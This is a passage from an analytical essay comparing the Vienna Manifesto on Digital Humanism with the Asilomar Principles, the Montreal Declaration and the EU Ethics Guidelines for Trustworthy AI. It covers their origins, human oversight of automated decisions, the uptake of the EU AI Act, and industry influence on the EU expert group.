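# The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism compared with the Asilomar Principles, the Montreal Declaration and the EU Ethics Guidelines

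## The four documents: who wrote them, why, and for whom

Between January 2017 and May 2019, four groups published legally non-binding principles for developing artificial intelligence (AI) or digital technology more broadly. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in California, and the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence came out of a round of public workshops in Quebec. An expert group convened by the European Commission wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, the last of the four, grew from a workshop at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university.

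In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) listed similar official efforts in Denmark, Finland, Britain, Germany, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai, as well as those of international bodies. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, had coordinated the Commission's expert group and writes as an insider. The main subject of the Vienna Manifesto is digital humanism, the programme of shaping digital technology by human values and needs instead of letting it shape people. The other three documents are mainly about AI.

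### How each text came about

The Asilomar Principles are the oldest of the four documents. They were drafted by staff at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 on steering powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The staff read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend their Beneficial AI conference and revised the draft heavily. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* dates the conference to 5–8 January 2017 and puts attendance at more than 100. There, small groups critiqued the principles, added new ones and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. A final survey of all attendees measured support for each version. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled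 AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 final principles.

Under that rule, a little over a tenth of those present could block a principle, which probably favoured general wording, though it did not keep out large subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues", including superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The list has since gathered 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

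The Asilomar Principles have no stated addressees. Many of them have AI systems as their grammatical subject ("AI systems should be safe and secure") and assign the task to nobody in particular. Those that do give people a task mostly give it to researchers, development teams, and "designers and builders". Policy-makers are mentioned once, in a principle calling for "healthy exchange" between them and researchers. The principles have no legal force of their own, although a resolution in the California Legislature, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), recited them.

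The organisers in Montreal consulted the public. On 3 November 2017 the Université de Montréal launched a preliminary declaration with seven values proposed by experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Over the next months more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part in 15 workshops. According to the Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, groups of five to eight people discussed a scenario set in 2025 with a facilitator. In one scenario, Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, stays in her own home with the help of a robot that prepares her pills, talks with her and lets her family check every interaction. Participants asked whether her relatives and the medical staff were still responsible for her, and whether she wanted her family to know everything. Another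 group discussed connected kitchen devices that pass a couple's eating and sleeping habits to their health insurer, and proposed an overhaul of consumer protection law.

The final Montréal Declaration appeared in December 2018 with ten principles in 62 clauses. It dropped justice and knowledge as headings and added solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability. It is hard to tell how much of this change came from the citizens. Experts picked the values at the start, and an academic team of 18, all but one from Quebec institutions, wrote the final text. According to the credits, the team's work "draws on" a citizen consultation, which is much less than co-authorship. Still, of the four groups, only this one asked laypeople to consider concrete cases before it settled its wording.

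The Montreal team addressed any person, organisation or company that wishes to take part in responsible AI development, including people who want to contest bad approaches or alert the public. It also addressed politicians, whom it expected to set up a framework for the digital transition quickly. The principles are ethical, but the team noted that others could translate them into political language and interpret them "in legal fashion". The team did not rank the principles, and it left the whole text open to revision.

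The EU Guidelines are the only one of the four documents that a public authority ordered. In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. In June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Expert Group), with 52 members from academia, industry, consumer organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. As Smuha explains, the Commission wanted two papers from them. The ethics guidelines were for practitioners, meaning those who develop or deploy AI. The policy and investment recommendations were for EU institutions and member states, so the group's advice to legislators is in that paper rather than in the EU Guidelines.

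The group had only six months to produce a first draft and nine to produce the final text, and it met in person nine times. It worked by consensus, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. Nobody did, although the first page carries a notice that not every member agrees with every statement. More than 500 people commented on the draft after it came out on 18 December 2018. The group then dropped the phrase "made in Europe" because it thought the guidance should cover any AI used in Europe, and it added a section on conflicts between principles. Commenters had also complained that the draft blurred law and ethics. Some thought this could allow ethics washing, the use of talk about ethics to delay or replace binding law. A small legal task force revised the text to remove the ambiguity.

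The final version of the EU guidelines dates from 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), it defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and moves from four principles to seven requirements and then to a list of questions for practitioners. The guidelines are addressed to "stakeholders" of every kind. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists companies, researchers, public services and individuals among them, and includes governments because they too develop and use AI. Compliance is voluntary. Smuha regards complaints about this as misdirected, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidance and an expert group has no power to make law. This answers the criticism of the group but leaves open whether the Commission was right to ask for non-binding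 guidance. Smuha defends the Commission by arguing that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had suspended work on new ones.

The Vienna workshop took place on 4–5 April 2019, a few days before the EU Guidelines appeared. TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics organised it, with support from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund and a department of the city government. Over 100 people from academia, government, industry and civil society attended, and the 12 invited talks covered the history of information technology, AI ethics and the economics of a digital world. According to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, the idea of a manifesto came up in the closing session, and participants finished the text together online over the following weeks. They wrote it quickly because they broadly agreed, and TU Wien's account mentions no threshold like Asilomar's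 or citizen panels like Montreal's.

TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) has 32 named authors. Fourteen gave Austrian affiliations, thirteen worked elsewhere in Europe and five in the United States. Most were academics; two came from the fund that had helped to pay for the workshop. More than 1,000 people and institutions have since signed. The authors address academic communities, industrial leaders, politicians, policy-makers and professional societies "all around the globe", and want all of them to take part in making policy. In practice they speak largely to their own profession, since six of the eleven principles concern research, universities, practitioners and education. They also accept a share of the blame for a situation they consider bad, writing of "our joint responsibility for the current situation", whereas the Asilomar signatories recognise that builders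 of advanced AI have a responsibility for its moral implications.

### What each text starts from

The Vienna Manifesto opens with a quotation from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web: "The system is failing". The symptoms it lists are web monopolies, extremism orchestrated by social media, filter bubbles, the loss of privacy and the spread of surveillance. None of these is specific to AI, and the term "AI" occurs only once in the text, in the tenth principle, which is about training engineers.

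In *Principles of digital humanism*, Prem (2024), a philosopher at the University of Vienna who takes part in the movement, describes a wave of disillusion in 2018, the year of Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism and of an issue of the magazine *Wired* that declared the internet broken. In Prem's account, the criticism was so sharp because the critics were mourning the early internet's promise of free exchange among scholars and citizens, a creative commons and open access to knowledge. Prem traces these ideals to the Enlightenment. In keeping with this diagnosis, the Manifesto calls for "enlightenment and humanism" and invokes the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who championed critical reason in the city between the wars.

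The Asilomar Principles start from an opportunity, whereas the Vienna Manifesto starts from a failing system. According to the Asilomar preamble, AI has already given people beneficial tools and, with the right principles, will offer "amazing opportunities" over "the decades and centuries ahead". The first principle makes the goal of research "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, because the Manifesto is about networks that billions of people already used, and the Principles are about a field of research whose main products lay in the future. But the starting point affects what people look for, whether that is who broke the system or how to avoid wasting the opportunity.

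The Montreal team started with citizens in both its procedure and its argument. After listing benefits and harms, the preamble names as the "first danger" the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. The team argues that numbers cannot settle what has moral value or what is socially desirable, so citizens must decide the ends for which a society runs risks. This argument gives the workshops a philosophical justification.

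The EU Guidelines have two starting points, which fit together a little awkwardly. The first is law. The Expert Group's draft derives its ethics from the fundamental rights in the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. For example, it begins with the right to respect for human dignity. Since human beings have value in themselves, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To exercise autonomy they need enough information to agree or refuse, so informed consent becomes a value that a developer can design for. Smuha adds that the approach also had a practical purpose, because human rights offered 52 very different people some common ground.

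The second starting point is the market. In the draft, the group judges that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "on the whole", and much of its argument for trust is commercial. It argues that people who trust AI will use it, and that Europe can build "a unique brand of AI" on ethics. The group even maintained that Europe can spread its ethical approach only if it is competitive. A sceptic could read this as using ethics to sell AI. A kinder and perhaps more accurate reading is that the Commission had paired investment with ethics in its strategy from the beginning, and that the group had to write for companies that were free to ignore it.

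### Whose good counts

The first principle of the Montreal Declaration requires AI to permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings", meaning any creature that can feel. The declaration therefore lets people use AI to pursue their preferences only if they do not harm other sentient beings, and a clause on solidarity discourages cruelty towards robots that look or behave like people or animals. The tenth principle demands "strong" sustainability, which the glossary defines to mean that man-made capital cannot make up for a loss of natural resources.

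The other texts put human beings at the centre. The Vienna Manifesto calls for a society "with humans at the center of technological progress", and mentions ecology only briefly in its preamble and in none of its eleven principles. The EU draft grants the human being "a unique status of primacy". It allows that harm to animals and the environment may fall under the duty to avoid harm, and the final text includes a requirement on environmental well-being that extends to "other living beings". The Asilomar Principles speak of the benefit of humanity, but their open questions for research include what legal and ethical status AI itself should have. The Vienna Manifesto does not raise that question, and it lists the blurring of "the human and the machine" among the effects of digital disruption.

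The word "humanism" is contested. Posthumanist critics, whose intellectual roots Prem traces through Adorno, Horkheimer and Foucault, argue that the humanist tradition's "human" was in practice a white European man, so the ideal served to exclude women and colonised peoples. They also argue that the tradition cares for humans at the expense of animals and the environment. In *What is digital humanism?*, Coeckelbergh (2024), writing as a "critical friend" of the Vienna movement, adds a problem specific to digital humanism. Digital humanists, like modern humanists since Descartes, define humans by contrast with machines, insisting that people are not robots and should not be treated as such. Coeckelbergh calls this a "negative anthropology" and argues for a more critical, posthumanist and political version of the programme.

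Prem replies that digital humanism, properly understood, is already a "critical post-humanism", meaning a humanism that takes the old charges against it seriously. Some writers use posthumanism for the belief that a super-AI will make human beings obsolete, which Prem rejects as alien to the whole movement. As evidence that digital humanism is critical in this sense, Prem cites its attention to colonialism and to the misrepresentation of women online, its criticism of computer science that caters only to the individual user, and its growing interest in sustainability. Prem also suggests replacing the search for a human essence with *humanitas* (kindness or care), a way of treating others that doesn't depend on listing features that machines lack.

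This is a fair description of where the movement has gone since 2019, but only a half-convincing defence of the Manifesto. The text offers Prem some support on the first charge, since its opening principle calls for inclusion and for efforts to overcome inequality. It offers almost none on the second, and Prem concedes that the environmental dimension is a recent addition. Digital humanism also still contrasts people with machines, as "Machines are not people" is the last of the five principles into which Prem condenses it. Prem admits to an unresolved paradox in a humanism built around computing, a discipline that models practically everything, including people, as a mechanism.

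### How far the texts agree

All four documents address privacy, transparency, responsibility and the sharing of benefits, and all call for some human control over what machines decide. Someone reading them together may well conclude that they are interchangeable.

The AI4People project examined this impression systematically in a 2018 report by Luciano Floridi and colleagues. It sorted the contents of six sets of principles, among them the Asilomar Principles and the preliminary Montreal text of 2017, under four headings from medical ethics: do good (beneficence), do no harm (non-maleficence), respect people's choices (autonomy) and treat them fairly (justice). It then added a fifth, explicability, which covers both whether people can understand a system and who is responsible for it. According to the Expert Group's draft, which adopted all five, the project had sorted nine principles from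 a Commission advisory group on ethics and 36 others. Later surveys have found similar agreement. Jessica Fjeld, lead author of *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, told its publisher, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), of "a convergence around general themes".

The agreement is real, but it depends on the headings being general. If the Vienna Manifesto had existed at the time, AI4People could have put the Manifesto's principle that regulators must intervene against technology monopolies under justice, but that heading would have mentioned neither regulators nor monopolies. The five headings also changed when the EU Guidelines were negotiated. The final Guidelines have only four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They omit beneficence, which Smuha lists among the points that divided the Expert Group most. The group's 52 members could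 not agree to keep "do good" as a principle, so its presence in a summary of everyone else's principles is weak evidence of consensus.

Several people took part in more than one of these projects. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist, signed the Asilomar Principles and then sat on the team that wrote the Montreal Declaration. Francesca Rossi of IBM signed at Asilomar and was one of Floridi's co-authors in AI4People. Jaan Tallinn co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. He took part in the Asilomar conference (CSER, 2017), and CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) names him among the 52 members of the Expert Group. Sabine Köszegi of TU Wien was also a member, as was Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna, who later pressed the digital humanists to become more posthumanist. This overlap may explain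 some of the documents' shared vocabulary.

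## What they ask for, and what became of it

The four texts share much of their wording, but they differ a good deal in what a person could demand under each. Suppose a city welfare office buys software that scores applications for housing support and shows caseworkers each score with a recommendation. The office turns down an applicant with a low score, and she suspects the software got her income wrong. None of the texts is law, so none gives her a legal claim, but each implies a different answer to what the office owes her.

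### One refused application

The fifth principle of the Vienna Manifesto requires that humans continue to make any decision that could affect human rights, with software supporting the decision but never replacing it. The applicant could demand that an official decide her case and answer for the result. If the software had sent the refusal by itself, the office would have broken this rule even if the score was accurate. She has a weaker claim to an explanation, because the third principle calls for laws that ensure the transparency of programs and algorithms but doesn't specify whether she could inspect them or only a regulator could.

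The Vienna rule is also very broad. Decisions about housing support plausibly affect a human right, but so do many routine administrative decisions. The Vienna Manifesto makes no exception for decisions in a person's favour, so on a strict reading the office could not even let the software approve obvious cases overnight.

The Asilomar Principles would give her much less. Under principle 16, humans choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI. Here those humans are the city council or the head of the office, and once they have chosen to delegate, a fully automatic refusal is consistent with the principle. Principle 7 is more useful to her, because under it she should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. But she has to show harm first, and she can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake without knowing the reasons for it. Only principle 8 requires a "satisfactory explanation",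 which a competent human authority must be able to audit, and it covers only judicial decisions, not those of a welfare office.

She would get the most from the Montreal Declaration. Clause 5.8 entitles her to know whether an AI system made the decision. Clause 5.2 requires the office to justify the refusal in language she understands, naming the factors that weighed most, as people would expect of a human making the same kind of decision. A letter stating only that her score was 41 would fail this test, because people would not accept that explanation from a caseworker. Clause 5.4 requires the office to report any error it discovers to those affected. Clause 5.5 opens the code of decision-making algorithms used by public authorities to everyone, except where misuse could cause serious danger. Clause 9.2 requires a human to make the final decision, "where time and circumstance permit", and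 that decision must be free and informed.

The exception in clause 9.2 is broad. An office with thousands of applications and six caseworkers can always say it lacks time, even if the city caused the shortage by cutting staff. The clause on open code may disappoint her too. In a system that learns from past cases, the code mostly describes how the learning works, and the reasons for her score are in numbers the system derived from other people's files. Publishing those files would breach the declaration's own principle on privacy.

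The EU Guidelines treat human oversight as a matter of degree. The European Commission lists three approaches. With a human in the loop, a person can step in at every decision. With a human on the loop, people shape the design and monitor the system while it runs. With a human in command, people oversee the system's wider effects and decide whether and when to use it. The Expert Group thought that stepping in at every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, and asked for more testing and stricter governance where people exercise less oversight. The office could therefore choose a lighter form of oversight than the Vienna Manifesto asks for, and make up for it with testing and governance.

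The applicant could still ask for an explanation suited to her and for accessible redress. If the office had chosen a more accurate model over one it could explain, it would have to document that trade-off and its reasons. If no acceptable trade-off existed, it should not use the system in that form. The assessment list turns these demands into questions for the office and its supplier. One is who the "human in control" is, and what moments or tools that person has for intervening. Another is whether they took safeguards "to prevent overconfidence in or overreliance on the AI system", and a third concerns mechanisms for redress. These questions are far more practical than anything in the other three texts. But the office assesses itself, so a careless one can tick "yes" throughout, and nobody has to show the applicant the answers.

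### When the human only approves

Three of the four texts rely to some extent on a person to decide or supervise, and the Vienna Manifesto relies on this almost entirely. One objection is that a caseworker who approves whatever the machine recommends decides nothing. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it. Researchers documented this tendency in aviation long before anyone applied the concept to welfare offices.

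Poland offers a close real-world parallel. From 2014 its job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks made the final decision, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they questioned fewer than one in a hundred of the software's results. The clerks cited a lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the process was objective, which suggests that the low figure did not simply reflect the software's accuracy.

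The Montreal Declaration comes closest to meeting the objection, because it requires the final decision to be "free and informed". A caseworker who has four minutes per file and must justify every departure from the score to a manager is hardly free. The Vienna Manifesto asks that decision makers be responsible and accountable, which gives a caseworker a reason to be careful but not the time. This can even make matters worse if the office sets the pace and the caseworker answers for errors, because the office can then blame the caseworker.

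The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare office might not avoid the restriction by having a caseworker confirm each score.

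A more radical answer is to stop relying on the individual overseer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up a proposal by the scholar Ben Green (2022) for institutional oversight. The office would first have to justify using the software at all and evaluate it, and a democratic body would then review and approve the plan. The post adds that a policy which ignores people's tendency to take shortcuts "cannot be labeled 'human centered'". That criticism is awkward for the Manifesto, which calls for humans to be at the centre of technological progress. Green's proposal fits the Manifesto's call for public debate about rules, but the fifth principle doesn't require it. Montreal's clause 5.6 comes closer, stating that where a public AI system has a significant impact on citizens' lives, they should have the opportunity and skills to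 deliberate on its objectives and the limits of its use. Institutional oversight might keep a bad system out of the office, but it would come too early to correct the applicant's income figure, so she would still need an appeal.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose an investigation finds that the software did misread her income. The Montreal Declaration is the most lenient of the four towards the software's developers. According to clause 9.5, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on those involved in developing or using an AI system that causes harm, provided that the system is proven reliable and was used as intended. The glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, "strictly superior to chance". On a literal reading, software that wrongly assesses 49 applicants in every 100 is reliable, and its developers are not to blame for the harm if it was used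 as intended.

The drafters can hardly have intended this. Clause 8.3 requires systems to meet strict reliability requirements before they reach the market, and the glossary treats reliability as a matter of degree. Blame also differs from liability, so the city could compensate the applicant even if no one was at fault. A sensible reliability threshold would still leave a harder problem. Clause 9.1 says that only human beings can be responsible for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations, but clause 9.5 excuses both developers and users when a reliable system fails. If the system causes harm without a human decision in between, responsibility still belongs to human beings, but possibly not to any particular person.

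Neither the Asilomar Principles nor the Vienna Manifesto allows builders this excuse. Asilomar's principle 9 makes designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, its misuse and its actions. Including misuse extends their responsibility beyond intended use, which is the limit in the Montreal Declaration. The Vienna Manifesto's ninth principle calls on practitioners everywhere to acknowledge a shared responsibility for the impact of information technologies, and adds that "no technology is neutral". Under either principle, the software company could not tell the applicant that it had only supplied a score. But both principles appeal to engineers' consciences and give the applicant nobody to sue. The EU Guidelines contain less about blame and more about procedure. They ask for systems that auditors can examine and for adequate redress when something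 goes wrong.

### Weapons, the environment and education

The documents differ more sharply over killing. Montreal's clause 9.3 requires that human beings always make the decision to kill, without the exception for time and circumstance in the clause before it. It does not settle whether a commander who launches a weapon that picks its own target an hour later has made that decision. Asilomar's principle 18 calls only for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, so a state that deployed such weapons without starting a race would not break it. The Expert Group named these weapons as a critical concern and supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position.

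The Vienna Manifesto contains nothing on weapons, although one of its authors, Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples, has written on autonomous weapons for years. The fifth principle arguably covers them, because it requires humans to make decisions that affect human rights, and a decision to kill affects the right to life. But readers have to infer this, so campaigners have little to quote on the manifesto's gravest application.

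Only the Montreal Declaration has a full principle on the environment. Its four clauses cover energy use and greenhouse gas emissions over the life of the hardware, including data centres; electronic waste and repair; damage to ecosystems from mining and disposal; and the duties of public and private bodies. The glossary also defines the rebound effect: when equipment becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that the total burden grows. This is a problem for the first clause, which aims for "the greatest energy efficiency" but sets no limit on total consumption. The EU Ethics Guidelines make the environment part of one of their seven requirements, and the Vienna Manifesto and the Asilomar Principles have no principle on it.

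The Vienna Manifesto's priorities are education and science, which take up five of its eleven principles. It calls for computer scientists to work with the social sciences and humanities, researchers to engage openly with society, and universities to offer curricula that combine engineering with the humanities. It also wants schools to teach informatics and its social impact as early as possible. Some of this is vague. The seventh principle gives universities "a special responsibility" of which they "have to be aware", but does not specify what they are responsible for.

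Still, the documents differ in their approach to education. Montreal's clause 2.4 promotes digital skills and critical thinking among citizens, so that they can cope with the technology and question it. The Vienna Manifesto calls for that for pupils too, but much of its emphasis is on training the people who will build the next system. In the welfare case, a better-trained engineer might have asked what happens to people whose income varies from month to month. Such training would help future applicants, but perhaps a decade later, and only if engineers have enough say in the company to act on what they learned.

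### Binding law or voluntary principles

The Vienna Manifesto is not binding, but it calls for binding rules rather than relying on conscience alone. Its third principle states that "effective regulations, rules and laws" must come out of a broad public discourse, and ensure accuracy, fairness, accountability and transparency. The EU Guidelines are also voluntary, but the Expert Group wrote that they do not substitute for current or future regulation and should not deter it. The two texts therefore disagree partly about when binding rules should come. In the subtitle of a 2019 article, Smuha describes the EU's approach as "a continuous journey" towards a framework for governing AI, with the guidelines as an early stage.

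One can reasonably argue for starting with principles, because a group can revise them quickly when the technology changes and they can cover conduct that no statute does. A law written too early may regulate the wrong thing. But voluntary principles work only if people act on them, and a developer who ignores them faces no penalty.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that condition for an older code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios involving ethical decisions at work. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The instruction had no observable effect.

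This counts against the expectation that reading a list of principles changes people's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the four texts here, because the participants responded to imagined situations after a single prompt, whereas a company could build a checklist into its contracts and reviews and make someone sign it. The EU's assessment list is such a checklist. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019, and the Expert Group published a final version in July 2020. The trial used a survey and interviews to collect suggestions for improving the list, but did not compare the products of companies that used it with those of companies that didn't, so the list's effect on what developers build remains unknown.

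### What legislators and funders took up

A voluntary text can also provide material for a law, as the EU Guidelines did for the AI Act. The EU published the Act, a binding regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, in July 2024. Recital 27 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to the Expert Group's guidelines and lists all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". Under Recital 7 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

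The recitals of the EU AI Act explain the law but are not binding, so it matters more which of the Ethics Guidelines' seven requirements reappear in the articles. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency all became duties for high-risk systems. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to ensure that the overseer has the necessary competence, training and authority. The welfare office would fall under these rules because the Act's Annex III lists systems that public authorities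 use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that legally affects them.

The applicant will have to wait for most of this. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose passage the law firm Cuatrecasas follows in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

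The delay was partly due to a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, a provider has to judge largely for itself what effective oversight means in a welfare office.

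The Asilomar Principles received a more explicit endorsement, but one with much less legal content. The California Legislature's resolution *ACR 215* (2018) expressed support for all 23 as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It passed the Assembly in June and the Senate in August. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the Senate vote was unanimous. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), an attempt to repeat the endorsement, passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0, and its recorded progress ends with referral to a Senate committee.

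Unanimity was easy because neither resolution requires anyone to do anything. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called the second "virtually identical" to the first and described the principles as meant to put people's well-being ahead of corporate profits, though the 23 include no such principle. The resolutions suggest that politicians liked the list, but are weak evidence that they had studied it.

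The Montreal Declaration has a link to an observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology, which is based at Université Laval and backed by Quebec's public research funds. The observatory's first director, Lyse Langlois, was on the team that wrote the declaration. The two projects took shape in the same period and probably both grew out of Quebec's research community, so this link is not enough to credit the declaration with creating the observatory.

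The Vienna Manifesto has been taken up in diplomacy and academia. In 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia endorsed digital humanism by name in the Poysdorf Declaration, a political statement without legal force. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund has financed research on digital humanism, but two of the Manifesto's authors work there, so they are partly carrying out their own programme. TU Wien also offers a plain-language version of the Manifesto, written by the EU project EUDHIT.

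The AI Act does not belong on this list, although it contains a rule on human oversight and the Manifesto's best-known principle is about human decisions. The Act's recitals cite the Expert Group, which had published its draft months before the Vienna workshop met. The Act also requires only that a person be able to oversee a high-risk system and override it, while the Manifesto requires that a person make the decision. A welfare office could comply with Article 14 and still let software refuse applications while a supervisor watches, which the fifth Vienna principle forbids.

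## How they treat the power of companies and governments

Requiring an official to decide the applicant's case leaves open who owns the software, what the owner may charge for it, and what else the city does with her data. The four groups disagree more about the power of companies and governments than about oversight, both on who has too much power and on what should be done about it.

### Who has too much power

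The Vienna Manifesto blames companies. Its fourth principle calls on regulators to intervene against tech monopolies because these "concentrate market power and stifle innovation", and adds that governments should not leave all decisions to markets. The preamble lists surveillance among the symptoms of a failing system but doesn't identify who is watching whom. The principles present governments only as the ones who should act. They offer little to citizens who worry more about state power, such as the police, than about tech companies, beyond the second principle, on privacy and free speech.

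The Montreal Declaration seeks to limit the power of both governments and companies. Clause 2.3 forbids public institutions to use AI to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life, and clause 2.2 forbids anyone to impose a lifestyle through oppressive surveillance, evaluation or incentives. Clause 5.3 lets public authorities inspect code, including private code. Clause 7.6 calls for a varied supply of AI systems in each type of service, so that no de facto monopoly forms and undermines individual freedoms. The Vienna Manifesto opposes monopolies for a narrower reason, to protect competition and innovation.

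The Montreal Declaration's equity clauses go further. Clause 6.2 requires AI to help eliminate domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. Philosophers often use "domination" to mean being at someone's mercy, even if that person treats you well. In that sense, the clause covers nearly every employer and every large platform. Clause 6.5 treats people's online activity as labour that creates value, but doesn't specify whether they should be paid for it. Clause 6.7 supports "commons algorithms", which people share as a public resource, and the open data needed to train them.

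The Asilomar Principles treat states and companies as equally capable of abusing AI. Principle 15 calls for broadly shared prosperity. Under principle 17, those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which society depends. Principle 23 reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". None of the 23 principles mentions a regulator or a remedy. Principle 23 concerns the purpose of developing superintelligence, not who owns it, so a single company could own the most powerful system in the world and arguably comply by professing to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI, for example, has long described its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence does so.

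The Expert Group focused mainly on power within particular relationships. In its draft, it asks practitioners to pay special attention to "asymmetries of power or information", such as those between employers and employees or businesses and consumers. It also raises concerns about mass surveillance and about public authorities scoring citizens' moral character. Company size plays little part in its treatment of power. The Commission saw the guidelines partly as a way to strengthen companies, since Europe's AI sector had fallen behind those of the United States and China. Its vice-president Andrus Ansip called ethical AI a "win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe", according to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019).

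### The case for each approach

Prem argues for changing the structure of the market, as the Vienna Manifesto recommends. Cheaper hardware made large online platforms possible, and people's use of them produced personal data on an unprecedented scale. Companies became powerful by using this data to build models that predict what people will do. Network effects then protect these companies. Each new user makes a service more valuable to the next, so users gather in one place, and a new competitor has to pay for expensive infrastructure before it has any users. A rule that limits only how a platform uses its predictions leaves the company with the data and the money to lobby against the rule. But competition would not necessarily end surveillance. Five social networks funded by advertising might collect as much data as one, and compete harder for people's attention.

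The Montreal Declaration's emphasis on citizens has an advantage over relying on competition law. Splitting up the supplier of the welfare software would not settle what the city should use scores for. People who can read the code, debate the system's aims or switch to a shared alternative have some say over the supplier, whatever its size, and over the city, which competition law barely touches. But few people want to spend their free time auditing software, and somebody still has to pay for the computers that run a commons algorithm.

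The Asilomar approach relies on norms among developers, which can cross borders more easily than a regulator can and can take effect before legislators understand the technology. Jessica Cussins of the Future of Life Institute argued in 2018 that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". Such norms can change what a company does, but they may not last. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google decided not to renew it and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025.

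The EU approach attaches duties to particular uses, so it works regardless of a company's size. The firm that sold the welfare office its software might have 20 employees and still cause someone to lose her home, and no competition authority would look at it. The approach works less well for a company whose power comes from being present everywhere, because each of its products could pass its own check while nobody examined them together.

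### The red lines and the charge of ethics washing

Companies were well placed to shape the EU Guidelines. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the Expert Group's 52 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and 26, or half the group, when lobby associations were included. They counted four experts in ethics and no academic specialist in data protection. The software company SAP had an employee in the group, belonged to a lobby association with a seat there, and had the group's chair on its supervisory board. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member, called the group "too industry-dominated".

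Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four ethicists. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. After several workshops they proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Pachl attributed its removal to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

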